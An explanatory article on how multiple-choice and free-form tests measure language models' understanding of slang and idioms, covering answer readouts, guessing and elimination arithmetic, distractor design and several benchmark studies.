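# Multiple-choice and free-form tests of language understanding: wrong options, answer position and similarity scoring

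## The two formats, and a slang test that used both

Multiple-choice and free-form tests are the two usual ways to measure how well a language model understands a word, an idiom or a passage. A language model, the kind of program that chatbots such as ChatGPT run on, is trained on a very large amount of text and continues whatever text it receives. In a multiple-choice test, the model picks one of several candidate meanings. In a free-form test, it writes the meaning itself, and a person or another program judges how good the answer is.

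The same model can look much stronger on a multiple-choice test than on a free-form one. Wu and Sun (2025), in *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on entries from a slang dictionary. It picked the right definition 98.9% of the time, but the definitions it wrote itself had an average similarity of 0.520 to the dictionary's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

### Items, and how to read off a choice

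A multiple-choice item has a stem, which is the question, and a list of options, normally labelled A, B, C and D. The option counted as correct is the key, and the wrong options are distractors. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, gives an example from a set of school science questions. The question is which material mainly makes up Earth's core. The key is iron (B), and the distractors are basalt (A), magma (C) and quartz (D).

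Multiple choice is popular because open questions are hard to mark. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. An evaluator has to decide whether a model's answer belongs to the set of correct answers, which is enormous in ordinary language because people can phrase the same answer in many ways. A multiple-choice question reduces that set to one answer, so a computer can do the marking. Chandak and colleagues argue that this also changes the task, because the model has to tell the correct answer apart from the wrong options rather than produce one itself.

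At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Evaluators have three ways to turn those probabilities, or the text that results from them, into a choice.

One way to read a model's multiple-choice answer is to take the most probable letter. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the software compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) used this as its main readout for 41 models and kept written replies as a check. The method takes little compute and always returns a letter, but that letter may not be the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that opens "A possible answer could be C", which this method would score as A.

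Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found a more extreme case. They showed Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a reading question with options A to D and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, allowing only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as replies. The model began by answering the reading question itself. In their printed example, it gave the letter A a probability of almost 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about five in a trillion. A scorer that looks only at the five numbers rescales their probabilities to add to 1 and reports the result as a forecast.

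The second way is to let the model reply and then read the letter in its reply. The practical reason for this, according to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), is that many companies' interfaces, including Anthropic's for Claude 3, returned text without token probabilities. OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o gave probabilities, but only for the 20 most likely tokens, which in practice included the option letters, according to *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark built on fables. If the software always takes the most likely token and the reply begins with an option letter, that letter is also the most probable one. Longer replies need a rule for finding the model's choice. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) found that the rule used changes the score, often to the model's disadvantage, and that using another model to find the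 choice introduces its own systematic errors.

The third way ignores the letters and asks how likely the model finds the text of each option. In the Earth's core example, the software puts "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" in turn after "Answer:" and computes the probability of each. In the version Gu and colleagues call the cloze format, the model never sees the options side by side. Longer options need a correction, because every extra token multiplies in another probability below 1. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) gives a common one, an average over the T tokens of the option's text:

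score = (1/T) × the sum of log P(token | question and the option's earlier tokens)

Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.4, and another is two tokens with probability 0.5 each. The raw probabilities are 0.4 and 0.25, so the short option scores higher. The average log probabilities per token are log 0.4 and log 0.5, so the long one scores higher. Gu and colleagues list two other corrections. One divides by the number of characters. The other compares the option's probability after the question with its probability after the word "Answer:" alone, which offsets the advantage of phrases that are common anyway. None of the three corrections works for an option such as "none of the above", which makes no sense without the other options.

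The choice of readout can change a score substantially. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that ran MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Meta's early model LLaMA-65B scored 0.637 when the program read the letter the model wrote, 0.636 when it compared letter probabilities, and 0.488 when it compared the likelihoods of the full options, including both letter and text. On that last readout, LLaMA-65B also fell behind a rival, Falcon-40B, which it had beaten on the other two. The prompts differed slightly between the programs, so the readout may not account for the whole gap. In published figures collected by Gu and colleagues, the newer Llama-3-8B scored 60.2 in the cloze format and 78.6 with lettered options on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Readers therefore need to know the readout behind each multiple-choice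 score before comparing them.

### Free-form answers and their scores

In a free-form test, the evaluator usually compares the model's answer with a reference answer written by a person. Exact match accepts only an answer identical to the reference, character for character, so it suits little beyond names and dates. Word-overlap scores measure how many words the two texts share; ROUGE-L, for example, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, even with other words in between. Embedding similarity uses a trained network to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A model grader is a second language model that judges the answer, either by checking whether it means the same as the reference (answer matching) or without a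 reference. Human graders are slow and expensive, but researchers generally treat their verdicts as the standard for checking the automatic methods.

Some of these methods mark each answer right or wrong, and others score it on a scale. If a grader accepts 70 out of 100 answers, the result is a share of correct answers, so it is natural to compare it with a multiple-choice percentage. An average overlap or similarity of 0.70 is not a share of correct answers, even though the number looks similar.

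### Wu and Sun's three tasks

Wu and Sun published their study in November 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, a computational-linguistics conference. They mainly asked whether the slang that language models invent resembles the slang people use. They collected 58,197 invented usages from GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, and compared them with 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary. Each entry has a term, a definition and an example sentence.

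The comprehension tests come late in the paper, and they serve to show how much a model can learn from each kind of slang. Wu and Sun took the version of Llama-3-8B that Meta had trained to follow instructions and fine-tuned copies of it, which means that they trained each copy further on a small set of new examples. Each copy got a set of 1,000 usages, a fifth of them held back for validation. One set came from the dictionary. Another held GPT-4o's slang for meanings taken from the dictionary, and a third held slang for which GPT-4o had supplied the meanings as well. They then gave the original Llama, the three copies and GPT-4o the same three tasks:

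- Task 1 shows a sentence with the slang word blanked out, together with the word's definition, and asks the model to pick the missing word from four.
- Task 2 shows the word and the sentence, and asks the model to pick the definition from four.
- Task 3 shows the word and the sentence, and asks the model to write a concise definition.

For each task they sampled 500 examples from dictionary entries held out of the fine-tuning and 500 from OpenSubtitles-Slang, a benchmark that Sun and other colleagues had made earlier from film and television subtitles. The subtitles are an outside check, since the fine-tuning data and the dictionary test share a source.

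The paper prints a few dictionary entries in full, and four of them are enough to build a Task 2 item by its recipe. The item is an illustration and need not have been in the test. Start with the entry for "bruddah". The word and its example sentence, "Safe, my bruddah", go into the stem, and the dictionary's definition, "alternate spelling of brother", becomes the key. Next, draw three other entries at random and discard everything except their definitions. Suppose the draw gives "cat off", "crop dust" and "cuckoo". Finally, shuffle the four definitions and label them:

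A. crazy.
B. to flatulate while walking through an area or by group of people.
C. alternate spelling of brother.
D. Doing something out of the ordinary or stupid.

The software records C as the correct label. The prompt requires a single letter in a fixed format, with no explanation. Only that letter is scored, so it does not affect scoring that one option has one word and another has twelve. Because the distractors come from unrelated entries, some may not fit the sentence grammatically, as "crazy" does not fit after "my".

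Task 1 uses the same entry in reverse. The model sees "Safe, my ___" and the definition, and picks the missing word from "bruddah" and three random words. Task 3 has no options. The model writes its own definition, which Wu and Sun scored against the dictionary's as the reference answer, using Sentence-BERT (SBERT), a family of networks that turn a sentence into one embedding. That comparison can be awkward. For "bruddah", a model might write "a friendly way to address a close male friend". This is arguably a more useful account of the word in that sentence than the dictionary's note on spelling, but the two share no content words.

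### The scores

Wu and Sun report averages over ten runs. The scores for Tasks 1 and 2 are the shares of correct choices, and the score for Task 3 is the mean SBERT similarity.

| Model | Dictionary: Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Subtitles: Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.959 | 0.989 | 0.520 | 0.965 | 0.913 | 0.501 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.891 | 0.910 | 0.471 | 0.928 | 0.844 | 0.464 |
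| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on dictionary entries | 0.882 | 0.914 | 0.500 | 0.926 | 0.828 | 0.487 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on GPT-4o slang for dictionary meanings | 0.886 | 0.913 | 0.494 | 0.924 | 0.838 | 0.481 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on GPT-4o slang with GPT-4o's own meanings | 0.889 | 0.914 | 0.486 | 0.922 | 0.852 | 0.475 |

GPT-4o scores highest in every column. Its Task 2 score of 0.989 on the dictionary's definitions amounts to five or six wrong choices in 500, against 45 for the original Llama. On the subtitles, its Task 2 score drops by 0.076, to 0.913, while its Task 3 similarity score drops by only 0.019. The two scales are not comparable unit for unit, but someone who saw only the Task 3 column would have little reason to suspect that picking a definition was clearly harder on the subtitles.

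Fine-tuning on dictionary entries barely changed Llama's choices on the dictionary test. Task 1 fell by 0.009 and Task 2 rose by 0.004, which is two items in 500. Task 3 rose from 0.471 to 0.500, closing well over half of the gap to GPT-4o. On the subtitles, the fine-tuned model picked the right definition less often than before (0.828 against 0.844), but the definitions it wrote scored higher (0.487 against 0.464). The drop in Task 2 is only eight items, and a different draw of 500 could produce a change of that size, so it is weak evidence that the model got worse at choosing. But the Task 2 scores give no sign that it learned much about what slang words mean.

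Wu and Sun write that fine-tuning improved the definitions, "arguably" because it guided the model towards sentences that "better conform with the dictionary style". The training text fits this explanation. It consisted of slang words, each followed by a definition and a usage, with no multiple-choice questions, so it gave the model many examples of how definitions are worded.

The last row of the table adds support that the paper does not make explicit. GPT-4o largely invented the slang in that training set, both words and meanings, such as "jugglework" for balancing many tasks at work and "cringeflash" for a rush of embarrassment at an old memory. Training on invented slang can hardly have taught Llama what real entries in the Online Slang Dictionary mean, yet it raised Llama's Task 3 score on those entries from 0.471 to 0.486, about half the gain from training on the dictionary's own entries.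 At least that half seems to have come from form. The rest could come from a closer match to this dictionary's conventions or from some real knowledge of slang, and the study cannot separate the two.

Wu and Sun did not have people grade the Task 3 definitions, so their results can't show whether, or how often, the similarity score differs from human judgement, though they raise the possibility that it does. In their limitations, they say that numerical measures may miss some of the richness of slang and encourage human studies as a next step. Denitto and Savoldi (2026) took that step on a small scale in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* They had newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, define queer slang terms, then scored the definitions automatically and labelled 200 of them by hand. They note that a correct definition may get a lower score because the model added a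 second valid sense or explained the example sentence.

Wu and Sun's models are also old. GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B date from 2024, and by September 2026 Guo and colleagues were using GPT-6-astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as graders. The table is therefore a poor guide to what current models know about slang. The study's design is still useful because it tested the same models in both formats on the same kind of material.

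GPT-4o could have scored 0.989 without exact knowledge of the slang. Each correct answer only required choosing the key over three definitions of other words, which it could also do with a rough idea of the meaning or because only one option suited the sentence.

GPT-4o's average similarity of 0.520 could mean that many of its definitions were wrong, or that correct definitions tend to score about that when they are not in the dictionary's words. Elsewhere in the study, when Wu and Sun removed duplicates from the invented slang, they counted two definitions of the same term as distinct in meaning if their SBERT similarity was below 0.8. By that rule, GPT-4o's average definition differs in meaning from the dictionary's, assuming that they used the same SBERT network for Task 3, which they do not specify. Yet GPT-4o nearly always recognised the dictionary's definition when it saw it. The average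 also doesn't show how the scores were spread. It could come from definitions that all scored near 0.52 or from an even split between 0.90 and 0.14.

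## What a score implies: the arithmetic of guessing and elimination

The way Wu and Sun built their multiple-choice test already limits what GPT-4o's 0.989 can mean. A test-taker who knows no slang and picks one of four definitions at random is right a quarter of the time, so the useful part of the scale starts at 0.25. The usual remedy is the correction for guessing, which moves blind guessing to 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. For n options per item,

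corrected score = (score − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

With four options, correcting a score of 0.989 for blind guessing gives (0.989 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.985, which suggests that guessing hardly mattered. But the correction doesn't account for guesses made after ruling out some of the options.

### Where the correction comes from

Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the history. When multiple-choice tests came into wide use, critics complained that people could earn points by luck, and that scores were higher than on comparable short-answer tests. Test designers responded by subtracting a fraction of the wrong answers:

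corrected number right = R − W/(n − 1)

R is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones. The reasoning assumes that people either know an answer or guess at random among all the options. With four options, random guessing yields one right answer for every three wrong ones, so dividing the number of wrong answers by three gives an estimate of the lucky right ones. GPT-4o's average of 5.5 wrong answers in 500 implies 1.8 lucky ones. That leaves 492.7 right answers not due to luck, which is again 0.985 of the total. The two formulas agree whenever the test-taker answers every item.

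The psychometrician Frederic Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible". In Frary's example, someone faces 15 four-option items and knows none of the answers, but can rule out one wrong option on each. Guessing among the other three gives 5 right and 10 wrong on average, so the corrected number right is 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔, even though the person knew no answers. Holster and Lake argue that knowledge of a word comes in degrees, so answers on vocabulary tests always reflect partial knowledge.

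The correction also doesn't change the ranking if every model answers every item, because it rescales all the scores by the same formula. Llama-3-8B's score on the dictionary falls from 0.910 to 0.880, and the gap between it and GPT-4o grows from 0.079 to 0.105.

Some exams penalize each wrong answer and let people skip items. On an item with n options, a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1/(n − 1), and a skipped item counts 0. A blind guess has an expected value of zero, but someone who has ruled out one option of four still expects to gain 1/3 − (2/3 × 1/3), or a ninth of a point. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried this scheme on 31 language models and found that it ranked them much as plain accuracy did, and that GPT models rarely skipped.

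### Guessing after elimination

Partial knowledge needs a different model, in which the test-taker has only a coarse sense of each word. They might know only that "bruddah" refers to a person, for example. They fail to rule out each of the three distractors with probability q, independently. They never rule out the key, and they guess at random among the remaining options.

If K distractors survive, the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + K). At q = 0.5, no distractor survives one time in eight, one survives three times in eight, two survive three times in eight, and all three survive one time in eight. The expected accuracy is

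1/8 × 1 + 3/8 × 1/2 + 3/8 × 1/3 + 1/8 × 1/4 = 0.469

For any q, the same sum simplifies to

expected accuracy = (1 − (1 − q)⁴) / (4q)

When q is small, accuracy is close to 1 − 1.5q, because each of the three distractors survives with probability q, and a test-taker left with one distractor picks it half the time. Accuracy therefore rises quickly as elimination improves. The last column of the table shows accuracy when eliminations are not independent and the test-taker rules out either all three distractors or none.

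| Chance of failing to rule out a distractor (q) | Expected accuracy, independent failures | Expected accuracy, failures all together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.985 |
| 0.007 | 0.989 | 0.995 |

A q of about 0.007, which means rejecting a random wrong definition more than 99% of the time, is enough to reproduce GPT-4o's score.

The last column assumes that the test-taker rules out either all the distractors on an item or none of them. This is the old know-or-guess assumption, since ruling out all of them amounts to knowing the answer and ruling out none amounts to guessing blindly. On that assumption, a score of 0.989 means that the test-taker knew 98.5% of the items and guessed the rest. The same score therefore fits both a test-taker who knows nearly every word exactly and one who knows none exactly but eliminates very well, so it does not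 show that the test-taker's knowledge was coarse.

Test-takers do not always fit the model of independent elimination. *The effect of the number of distractors* (2021) reports that students answered 90% of questions correctly with one distractor and 81% with seven. If the students knew 80% of the answers and guessed the rest blindly, they would score 90% and 82.5%, which is close. If they instead had an independent 20% chance of failing to reject each distractor (q = 0.2), they would score 90% with one distractor but only 52% with seven. The students' failures seem to have been concentrated in certain questions, so that they could reject every wrong option on most questions but few on the rest.

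Calaf Chica and García Tárrago (2021), in *Analysis of the reliability of multiple-choice tests with the Monte Carlo method*, combined the two kinds of knowledge. Their simulated test-takers know or don't know each option independently, including the key, and guess among the options they don't know. At 50% knowledge, a test-taker recognises the key half the time and otherwise eliminates wrong options as above, with q = 0.5. Expected accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.469 = 0.734. The correction for guessing lowers this to 0.646, still well above 0.5.

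False beliefs, by contrast, lower scores. In simulations without them, Calaf Chica and García Tárrago found that plain scoring overstated knowledge by 1.97 points out of 10 on average, and that penalising wrong answers overstated it by 0.75. When they gave the test-takers varying amounts of false belief, plain scoring understated knowledge by 0.33 points and the penalty version by 2.21. The elimination formula leaves out false beliefs. This matters less for Wu and Sun's test than for most, because a model that misunderstands a slang word will seldom find its mistaken definition among three random ones.

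### How coarse is coarse?

With random distractors, q is the share of the other dictionary entries that fit the test-taker's coarse idea of the word, because a distractor survives elimination if it fits that idea. If the test-taker knows only that the word refers to a person, and a tenth of the entries refer to people, then q is 0.1 and expected accuracy is 0.86.

The same calculation, run backwards, limits how vague GPT-4o's knowledge can have been. The q behind 0.989 is more exactly 0.0074, which corresponds to about 67 of the dictionary's 9,115 entries. If the model's knowledge was equally vague for every word, each word could have fitted about 67 definitions besides the right one. If the vagueness was concentrated in a few words, the average could be as high as 134. A model that could only tell nouns from verbs would not score this high, but one that couldn't separate a word from several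 dozen others with related meanings could.

One could also try to measure elimination directly. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs*, recommend borrowing elimination scoring from education research, and *Check The Scoreboard* tested one version. The model is asked to list every wrong option. Its score is the share of distractors on the list, or zero if the list includes the key. For the coarse test-taker above, the expected score is 1 − q. In practice, Llama-3.1 models tended not to eliminate options, and weaker models were less consistent between elimination and ordinary answering. One criterion for consistency was that a model should not eliminate the option it had picked when asked for the answer. A model's list of wrong options is therefore an imperfect guide to how it chooses an answer.

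### What random distractors guarantee

Random distractors may be easy to reject, but they have one strength that distractors written for the purpose lack. Each is the key of another entry. Wu and Sun's recipe amounts to drawing four entries at random and letting one of them supply the stem. Now hide the stem. For any four definitions drawn from N entries, the probability that a particular one is the key and the other three are its distractors is

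1/N × 1/(number of ways to choose 3 of the other N − 1 entries)

If the same four options are equally likely to appear together whichever one is the key, each has a probability of exactly 1/4 of being the key, and no method of studying the options alone can score above 25% on average. A long or oddly worded definition is no more likely to be the key than any other option. If a person or a language model writes the distractors separately, they may differ from the keys in style or length, and a solver could exploit the difference without reading the question.

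The guarantee applies only to a single item seen on its own. A solver who had learned from another item that "crazy" is the definition of "cuckoo" could eliminate "crazy" when it appeared as a distractor for "bruddah". The guarantee also applies only while the stem is hidden.

Random drawing is also flawed because nobody checks that the distractors are wrong. Suppose that 1% of entries mean nearly the same as the key. The chance that at least one of three distractors is such an entry is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Roughly 15 items in 500 would have a second defensible answer, which the software would mark as an error. A test-taker with perfect knowledge would have to guess between the two answers on those items and would score about 98.5% on average. GPT-4o's 98.9% is slightly above that average, but the difference is only two items and could easily be due to chance.

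The 1% is an assumption, and Wu and Sun's data only narrow the range. They grouped the dictionary's 9,115 definitions by similarity into 7,890 clusters of meaning. If no cluster held more than two definitions, a random distractor would share the key's cluster only about 0.003% of the time. If all the overlapping definitions belonged to one cluster, the figure would be 1.8%. The true figure probably lies between these, because slang has many words for a few subjects. Wu and Sun found a strong preference for taboo topics such as sex in the same dictionary.

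### What one shuffle does

Wu and Sun shuffled the options because a model that answers A to every item would otherwise score 100% if the correct option always came first and 0% if it never did. After a shuffle, the correct option is A in a quarter of the items on average, so the model scores 25% on average, the same as random guessing.

A single shuffle does not guarantee exactly 25%. Over 500 items, the standard deviation of the score is

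√(0.25 × 0.75 / 500) = 0.019

or about 1.9 points. *Guessing Error in Multiple-Choice Tests* gives a general formula for the part of a score's variance that comes from guessing: the number of items minus the score, divided by the number of options. For a score of 125 out of 500, that is 375/4, whose square root is 9.7 items, again 1.9 points. At GPT-4o's level the same formula gives only 1.2 items, because so few answers can be guesses.

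Shuffling the options stops position bias from raising a model's expected score, but the bias can still lower it. Suppose a model gets 95% of items right when it uses the content, but picks A regardless of content on a tenth of all items. After shuffling, its expected score is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 88%. It gets 95.5% right when the key is A and 85.5% right when the key is anywhere else. Someone who saw only the overall score would miss this ten-point gap and might attribute the lower score to missing knowledge. An evaluator can remove the chance variation in where the key falls by asking each question four times, with the key in each position once. A model that always answers A then scores exactly 25%, and the breakdown by position reveals the bias.

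Over Wu and Sun's ten runs, Llama-3-8B's dictionary score was 0.910, with a spread of 0.000. If each run had used 500 new items, a score at that level would have varied by about 1.3 percentage points between runs, so the ten runs almost certainly used the same items, probably in the same order. The small spread shows that the model answered consistently, but not how much its score depends on those particular items.

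### Choosing, verifying and generating

Guessing and elimination are possible because a multiple-choice test contains the answer. Chandak and colleagues state the difference formally. Let Q be the question, S the set of all texts a model could write, and A_Q the part of S that answers Q correctly. The key a belongs to A_Q, and the distractors w₁, w₂ and w₃ do not. They then define three tasks by what a perfect solver would do:

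- Discrimination: given Q and the set {a, w₁, w₂, w₃}, return a.
- Verification: given Q and any text r, return 1 if r is in A_Q and 0 if it is not.
- Generation: given Q alone, return some member of A_Q.

Choosing the correct option is, in one sense, strictly easier than verifying an answer. A perfect verifier can also discriminate, by checking the options one at a time and returning the one that passes. But a perfect discriminator can't necessarily verify, because it relies on one option being correct and has no way to indicate that every option is wrong.

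Either generation or verification can be harder, depending on the question. If a question has a single correct answer, a perfect generator can verify any text by producing the answer and comparing the two. If that answer can be worded in many ways, the generator must also be able to recognise a paraphrase. A verifier could generate an answer only by trying one text after another until one passed, which might take an astronomical number of attempts. Generation gets easier as the share of correct texts in S grows, and it can become easier than verification. Chandak and colleagues give the example of producing two graphs (networks of points and lines) that differ in structure. Drawing two with different numbers of lines is enough, whereas deciding whether two arbitrary graphs differ in structure can be very hard. Defining a slang word is usually closer to the single-answer case, because the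 word has one intended meaning that can be expressed in many ways.

Evaluators can test verification by showing the model each option separately and asking whether it is correct. An item counts only if the model accepts the key and rejects all three distractors. For the coarse test-taker, who accepts every option they cannot rule out, expected accuracy is (1 − q)³. At q = 0.5, this is 0.13, compared with 0.47 when choosing among the options. At q = 0.1, it is 0.73, compared with 0.86. The format removes the gain from guessing among options that have not been ruled out. But at the q that reproduces GPT-4o's 0.989, verification still gives 0.978, because random distractors are as easy to reject one at a time as side by side.

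Tests for language learners have the same problem. Stoeckel, McLean and Nation (2020), in *Limitations of Size and Levels Tests of Written Receptive Vocabulary Knowledge*, describe the Vocabulary Size Test, which lists a word's definition with the definitions of three other words of similar frequency. They argue that recognising a meaning takes less knowledge than recalling it, and cite evidence that recall scores predict reading proficiency better than recognition scores do. Frary writes that no theory can predict how much recognition helps, so it has to be measured by experiment.

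The elimination model shows how large the difference could be. The test-taker whose idea of each word fits the right definition and 67 others scores 0.989 when choosing among four random definitions. If they had to write a definition and picked one of those 68 meanings at random, they would be right about 1.5% of the time. A real model would probably do better, since some of the 68 meanings are more likely than others and a grader might accept a vague answer. A test-taker who knew every word exactly would be right every time in both formats.

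## Experiments that change the wrong options

A model needs only a rough idea of a slang word to reject three random definitions. Other researchers have used wrong options that are closer to the correct one, or many more wrong options, and some have removed the correct option.

### How researchers make distractors

Random sampling, the method Wu and Sun used, needs only a list of existing items. Near-neighbour sampling picks options that resemble the key. In *ChID*, Zheng, Huang and Sun (2019) built a fill-in-the-blank test of 3,848 Chinese idioms, which *Chengyu-Bench* (2025) describes as the standard benchmark for understanding them. For each blank, their software compares the key's embedding with those of all the other idioms. It discards any with a cosine similarity above 0.7, because too many of those are synonyms, and finds the ten most similar idioms among the rest. The distractors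 are three of those ten and three random idioms. One passage describes a time when everyone [blank] and "was scared to show up". The key means being unwilling to contact people. The near neighbours mean disappearing from the scene, living alone away from the crowd, and knowing one's place. One of the random idioms means proceeding without a hitch.

Neighbours can come from a concept database instead of embeddings. *Distractor Generation in Multiple-Choice Tasks* (Alhazmi, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an item about the organs of the respiratory system, with lungs as the key and ovaries, intestines and kidneys as the distractors.

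Test writers can also use mistakes that people have made. Alhazmi and colleagues describe a method that takes distractors from corrected texts by learners of English. For example, if a learner wrote "make homework" and a teacher changed it to "do homework", "make" could become a distractor for "do". Lee, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction*, used records from a Korean learning platform, where hundreds of students had answered each computing question. They trained a model to predict which of two distractors would attract more students. The model was right on 70% of 60 test pairs, and two professors were right on 71.7%. They then used its predictions to train another model to write tempting distractors. Evaluators can similarly collect language models' mistakes by asking a question without options and keeping the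 wrong answers.

A language model can write distractors when given the question and the key. In *D-GEN*, Byun and Choi (2025) used almost 100,000 existing questions to train Llama models to do this. Software then rejected any list that contained duplicates or the key. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that distractors from different language models resembled one another but generally differed from human-written ones. Model-written distractors may also contain clues to the key, which experiments can detect by hiding the question.

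Adversarial filtering keeps the wrong options that a model has trouble telling from the right one. Rowan Zellers and colleagues introduced it in 2018 with SWAG, a test in which a model reads the start of a scene and picks what happens next. A language model wrote many false endings for each scene, and classifiers were trained to tell them from the real one. The researchers repeatedly replaced false endings that the classifiers identified correctly with ones that the classifiers mistook for real. Within months, Google's language model BERT nearly matched human accuracy on SWAG. Zellers and colleagues responded in 2019 with HellaSwag, which used a stronger model to write the endings and BERT to filter them. BERT then scored below 50%, while people scored about 95%. The method makes a test hard for models like the one that did the filtering, but later models may still score well on it.

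### What a wrong choice reveals: two idiom tests

Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025), in *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap*, tested whether models know Quebec French idioms, such as "attache ta tuque avec de la broche" (literally "fasten your toque with wire"), which tells someone to brace themselves. For each idiom, the model has to pick the right definition from ten. GPT-4o-mini wrote the nine wrong definitions, given the correct one and a request for another that was "believable, but wrong".

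Software then scored each distractor's similarity to the key. The score was a weighted average of BERTScore, which compares word embeddings, and two measures of word overlap, BLEU and ROUGE. The software rejected any distractor that scored above 0.45, and GPT-4.1 wrote a replacement, with more randomness in each further round. The researchers checked the surviving distractors by hand, and the software put the key in a random position.

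The printed examples show why the hand check was necessary. For the key "to be angry, furious", the filter rejected "to be seized with great anger or fury", which is another correct answer. But it scored 0.456, just over the limit, so a paraphrase that shared fewer words with the key could have passed. The filter can also reject a good distractor because its wording is similar to the key's. For a key that reads "This expression means 'not at all'", the paper lists "This expression means 'wait a minute'" as accepted with a score of 0.40, but by the paper's weights it should have scored about 0.50 and been rejected.

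One accepted distractor for the anger idiom was "to be lost in thought". A model that knows only that the idiom describes a state of mind can't rule this out, so choosing it would suggest that the model knows little more than that. A random distractor would seldom describe a state of mind. Of the 111 models tested, 65.77% did significantly worse on Quebec idioms than on idioms from metropolitan French, and 9% did significantly better. Beauchemin and colleagues made the distractors for both sets in the same way, so the gap is less likely to come from easier wrong options in one set.

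*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) presents MIDI, a benchmark in 18 languages and dialects in which each wrong option has a defined role. Each idiom appears in contexts that use it figuratively and, where possible, in contexts that use it literally. The options are the figurative meaning, the literal meaning, a false figurative meaning and a false literal one. GPT-5 drafted the options and native speakers revised them, although for three of the languages and dialects they had to rewrite almost everything.

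An English item on the same plan could use the sentence "He kicked the bucket and milk ran across the floor". The options could be:

A. He died.
B. He struck a pail with his foot.
C. He gave up a habit.
D. He filled a pail with water.

The correct answer is B. A model that picks A probably knows the idiom but has ignored the milk. Picking C suggests it recognises an idiom without knowing what it means, and picking D suggests it reads the phrase literally but gets the action wrong. If the sentence were about a death, A would be correct, and picking B would suggest the model didn't know the idiom. If the distractors were three random definitions, a wrong choice could not distinguish these errors.

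In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, the three languages in MIDI with the most digital text, GPT-5.2 chose the correct meaning for 97.0% of figurative uses but only 35.2% of literal ones. A model that ruled out the two false meanings and guessed between the literal and figurative ones would score 50%. GPT-5.2 scored lower on the literal uses probably because it often chose the figurative meaning, which it identified 97.8% of the time when it saw the idiom without context. Mixtral 8×7B, an older open model, recognised fewer of the idioms but scored 67.0% on the literal uses. Random distractors would have hidden this problem, because they would not have included the figurative meaning.

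Part of the effect may come from the wording of the question, "What does the phrase [IDIOM] mean?" Someone asked this may reasonably give the idiomatic meaning even when the surrounding sentence uses the phrase literally. The low literal scores could therefore reflect an unclear question as well as a failure to use context.

Wrong choices also carry information when nobody has designed the options to provide it. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) compared estimates of models' ability based only on whether each answer was right with estimates based on the exact option chosen. Using the exact option gave an average of 101% more Fisher information per item, which means that roughly half as many items would measure ability with the same precision. Fisher information increased on every benchmark tested. The pattern of wrong choices gave a good estimate of a model's ability even without any record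 of which answers were correct.

### More options

A blind guesser scores 10% with ten options and 1% with a hundred, and a test-taker with partial knowledge has more options to rule out.

*MMLU-Pro* (2024), the best-known example of this approach, increased the number of options in MMLU from four to ten. Scores varied by about 2% across 24 ways of wording the prompt, compared with 4–5% on MMLU, and accuracy was 16% to 33% lower than on MMLU. But *MMLU-Pro* also removed trivial and faulty questions and added harder ones that require reasoning, so these differences can't be attributed to the extra options alone.

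*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) varied the number of options more directly. On school maths problems, it found no significant difference in accuracy between 5 and 11 options for GPT-4o or the Llama models. On a set of simple reasoning puzzles, every model's accuracy differed significantly between the two. A likely reason is that a model can work out the answer to a maths problem and then look for it in the list, so extra wrong numbers have little effect.

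*CLEAR* (2026) cut medical questions down to one wrong option, then restored the others one at a time. Accuracy fell with each addition, even for GPT-5.2. Most of the weaker models lost more from the first added option than from later ones. Guessing alone would produce this pattern, because a guesser's expected score falls from 50% to 33% to 25%. The raw scores therefore overstate how much the extra options confused the weaker models.

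Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, went much further, testing lists of 4, 10, 20, 50 and 100 options. The task is to find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing error in a list of otherwise correct Korean sentences. They used the same 30 faulty sentences at every list length. For each faulty sentence and list length, they ran 1,000 trials, drawing new distractors and shuffling the order each time. Averaging over the trials removes most of the effect of chance on which distractors appear and where the correct answer falls.

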